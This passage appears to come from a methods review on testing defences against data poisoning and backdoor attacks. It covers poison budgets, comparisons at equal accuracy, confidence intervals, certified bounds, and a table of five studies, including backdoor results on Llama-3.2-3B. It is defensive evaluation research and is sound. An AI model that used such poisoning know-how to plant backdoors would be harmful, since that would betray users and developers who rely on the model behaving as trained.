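A test at a single poison budget can make almost any defence look good or bad. In the Llama-3.2-3B experiments, DP-SGD stopped a backdoor with 67 poisoned examples but not one with 3,367. The tester should increase the number of poisoned examples until the attack succeeds about half the time, both with and without the defence. The ratio of the two numbers shows how many times more poisoned examples the attacker needs when the defence is used.

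Averaging the number of poisons needed over successful attacks is misleading, because it leaves out the attacks that failed. A median over all the targets avoids this problem if the attack succeeds against more than half of them, because failed attacks can be counted as needing more poisons than the largest number tried.

If the attack still fails when poisons make up half the data, the most likely explanation is a fault in the attack, because a model that learns from its data at all should learn something from the poisoned half.

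### Comparing models of equal accuracy

A model that has learned very little is hard to poison. Abad and colleagues re-tested one defence, AIBD, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 0%, but accuracy was only 3.5%. The problem is obvious when accuracy is this low, but the same effect is easy to miss when the loss of accuracy is smaller.

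To check whether a defence does more than make the model less accurate, the tester can plot attack success against clean accuracy for a range of clipping norms C and noise levels σ. Geiping and colleagues plotted their results for noise this way. The plot also needs a second curve for undefended models weakened by stopping training early, shrinking the network or removing clean data. Clipping and noise help only where their curve is below this one. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, DP-SGD cut the success of gradient matching from 65% to 4% but lowered accuracy to 76%. If only 5% of attacks had succeeded against an ordinary model stopped at 76% accuracy, early stopping would give about the same protection with much less computation. If 50% had succeeded, most of the protection would have come from clipping and noise.

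The attacker should craft new poisons for the weakened models too, with the same effort. The tester also has to train the defended model on clean data and count how many targets it assigns to the attacker's class, because the attack did not cause those errors.

To find out which part of DP-SGD matters, the tester also trains one model with clipping alone and one with noise alone, and compares them with the undefended and fully defended models. The noise-only model has to use the same absolute noise level, σC, as full DP-SGD. Each model needs its own learning rate and its own poisons. Otherwise clipping may seem to help only because the attacker crafted the poisons for a model without it.

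All four versions also need accuracy figures for each class and for any small group that matters to the developer, because average accuracy can hide harm to rare examples. The test set must contain enough of these examples to measure accuracy precisely. If a model classifies 90 of 100 examples from a rare group correctly, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

### How many attempts are enough

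Schwarzschild and colleagues note that some original attack papers used as few as 10, 30 or 50 trials per experiment. They ran 100 and reported the standard error of each success rate:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of trials. For 92 successes in 100 trials, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide on each side. But the formula gives an error of zero when no attack succeeds, which cannot be right. (Schwarzschild and colleagues set p to one half when there are fewer than five successes or failures.)

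When no attack succeeds, a better approach is to calculate how high the true success rate could be before that result became unlikely. If the true rate is q, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when q is 2.95%. Zero successes in 100 attempts therefore still allow a true rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. The limit rises to 14% with 20 attempts and 26% with ten. EPIC's perfect result on Tiny ImageNet came from ten trials, which makes the 30% success rate found in a later test less surprising.

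When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval is a good choice. Its two ends are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Hong and colleagues report that 13 of 73 single-poison attacks succeeded when DP-Adam was used for retraining, which is 17.8%. The interval runs from 10.7% to 28.1%. Without the defence, 34 of 73 succeeded, and the interval runs from 36% to 58%. The two intervals are far apart, so the reduction against this attack is real, but the remaining risk could be one target in nine or more than one in four.

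The success rate also depends on the denominator. Hong and colleagues define the rate over 100 targets but divide by 73 here. If the attacker tried and failed to make a usable poison for the other 27, the rate would be 13%, with an interval from 8% to 21%.

Small differences between defences take many more trials to detect than large ones. A tester needs about 280 targets for each defence to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 1% from one of 5%.

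For backdoors, the number of training runs matters more than the number of test inputs. A tester can run 10,000 images containing the trigger through a single poisoned model, but all the results depend on one random draw of initial weights, batches and noise. If the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average of five runs has a standard error of about 9 points, however many images each run includes. Abad and colleagues trained the same networks ten times each under a BadNets attack. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them.

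Choosing the best result from many also creates a bias. If 300 poison sets all have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 20 inputs, the best set will almost certainly appear to succeed at least 30% of the time. The tester should therefore retrain on the chosen set with new random seeds and count only the new results. The same applies to a defender who tries many values of C and keeps the one that resisted the attack best.

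A full test takes a lot of computing time. Testing four versions of the model with five poison budgets and 100 targets requires 2,000 training runs. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for about 2,800 experiments. A tester with less time could search for strong attacks on a small model and do the repeated runs only for the settings that the developer intends to use.

### What attacks and certificates can establish

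Let V(k) be the highest success rate that any attacker with k poisons could achieve. Nobody can measure V(k) directly, but a test and a proof limit it from opposite sides:

success rate of the best known attack ≤ V(k) ≤ limit from a certificate

Apart from sampling error, the damage an attack does is a lower bound on the risk, so a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail. Three attacks on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data, had very different effects. Koh and colleagues raised the test error by 1.1 percentage points with a simple version of their gradient-based attack and by 7.5 points with a version that adjusted to the filters as it ran. A specialised attack by Steinhardt and colleagues had raised it by 39 points.

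On the same digits with at most 3% poison, the two limits are close together. Steinhardt and co-workers had proved that no attack could do much damage if the defender used both filters based on distance from the class centre. The attack by Koh and colleagues hardly changed the test error, and given that proof, its failure reflects real robustness.

For DP-SGD, the gap between the measured attack success rate and the group privacy bound is usually wide. In the Llama-3.2-3B experiments at a privacy budget of 1, an attack with 67 poisons succeeded 2% of the time, but the bound allows any rate up to 100%. We can't tell from this evidence whether the defence is very good or useless.

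Better attacks raise the lower limit on the damage a poisoner can do, and better proofs reduce the upper limit. Until the two are close, a developer who needs assurance should rely on the upper limit. Both limits must apply to the same system, whether a single model or a vote among many models.

### What five studies tested

The table applies the procedure to four studies of clipping, noise or differential privacy and to *GradSentry*, which filters examples instead of clipping them. Only GradSentry's developers designed poisons with the defence in mind, although they did not search directly for poisons that the filter would miss. GradSentry needs no separate comparison at equal accuracy, because the filtered model's accuracy was within two percentage points of the undefended model's in all 16 main experiments.

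| Study | Poisons designed for the defence | Poison budgets | Clipping and noise tested separately | Compared at equal accuracy | Harm to subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | No | Up to 40% of the clean data; in targeted attacks, raised from a single poison | Clipping alone and with noise, but not noise alone | No | No |
| Oprea and Jagielski | No | Five copies of each target | Each alone, in different algorithms, but never both | No | Measured for individual examples |
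| Xu and colleagues | No | 100, 500 or 25 examples, depending on the dataset | Each alone and both together | No | No |
| Razmi and colleagues | No | 500 and 2,500 images | Each varied while the other stayed fixed | No | No |
| *GradSentry* | Partly | 1% to 90% of the data | Does not apply | Yes, in effect | No |
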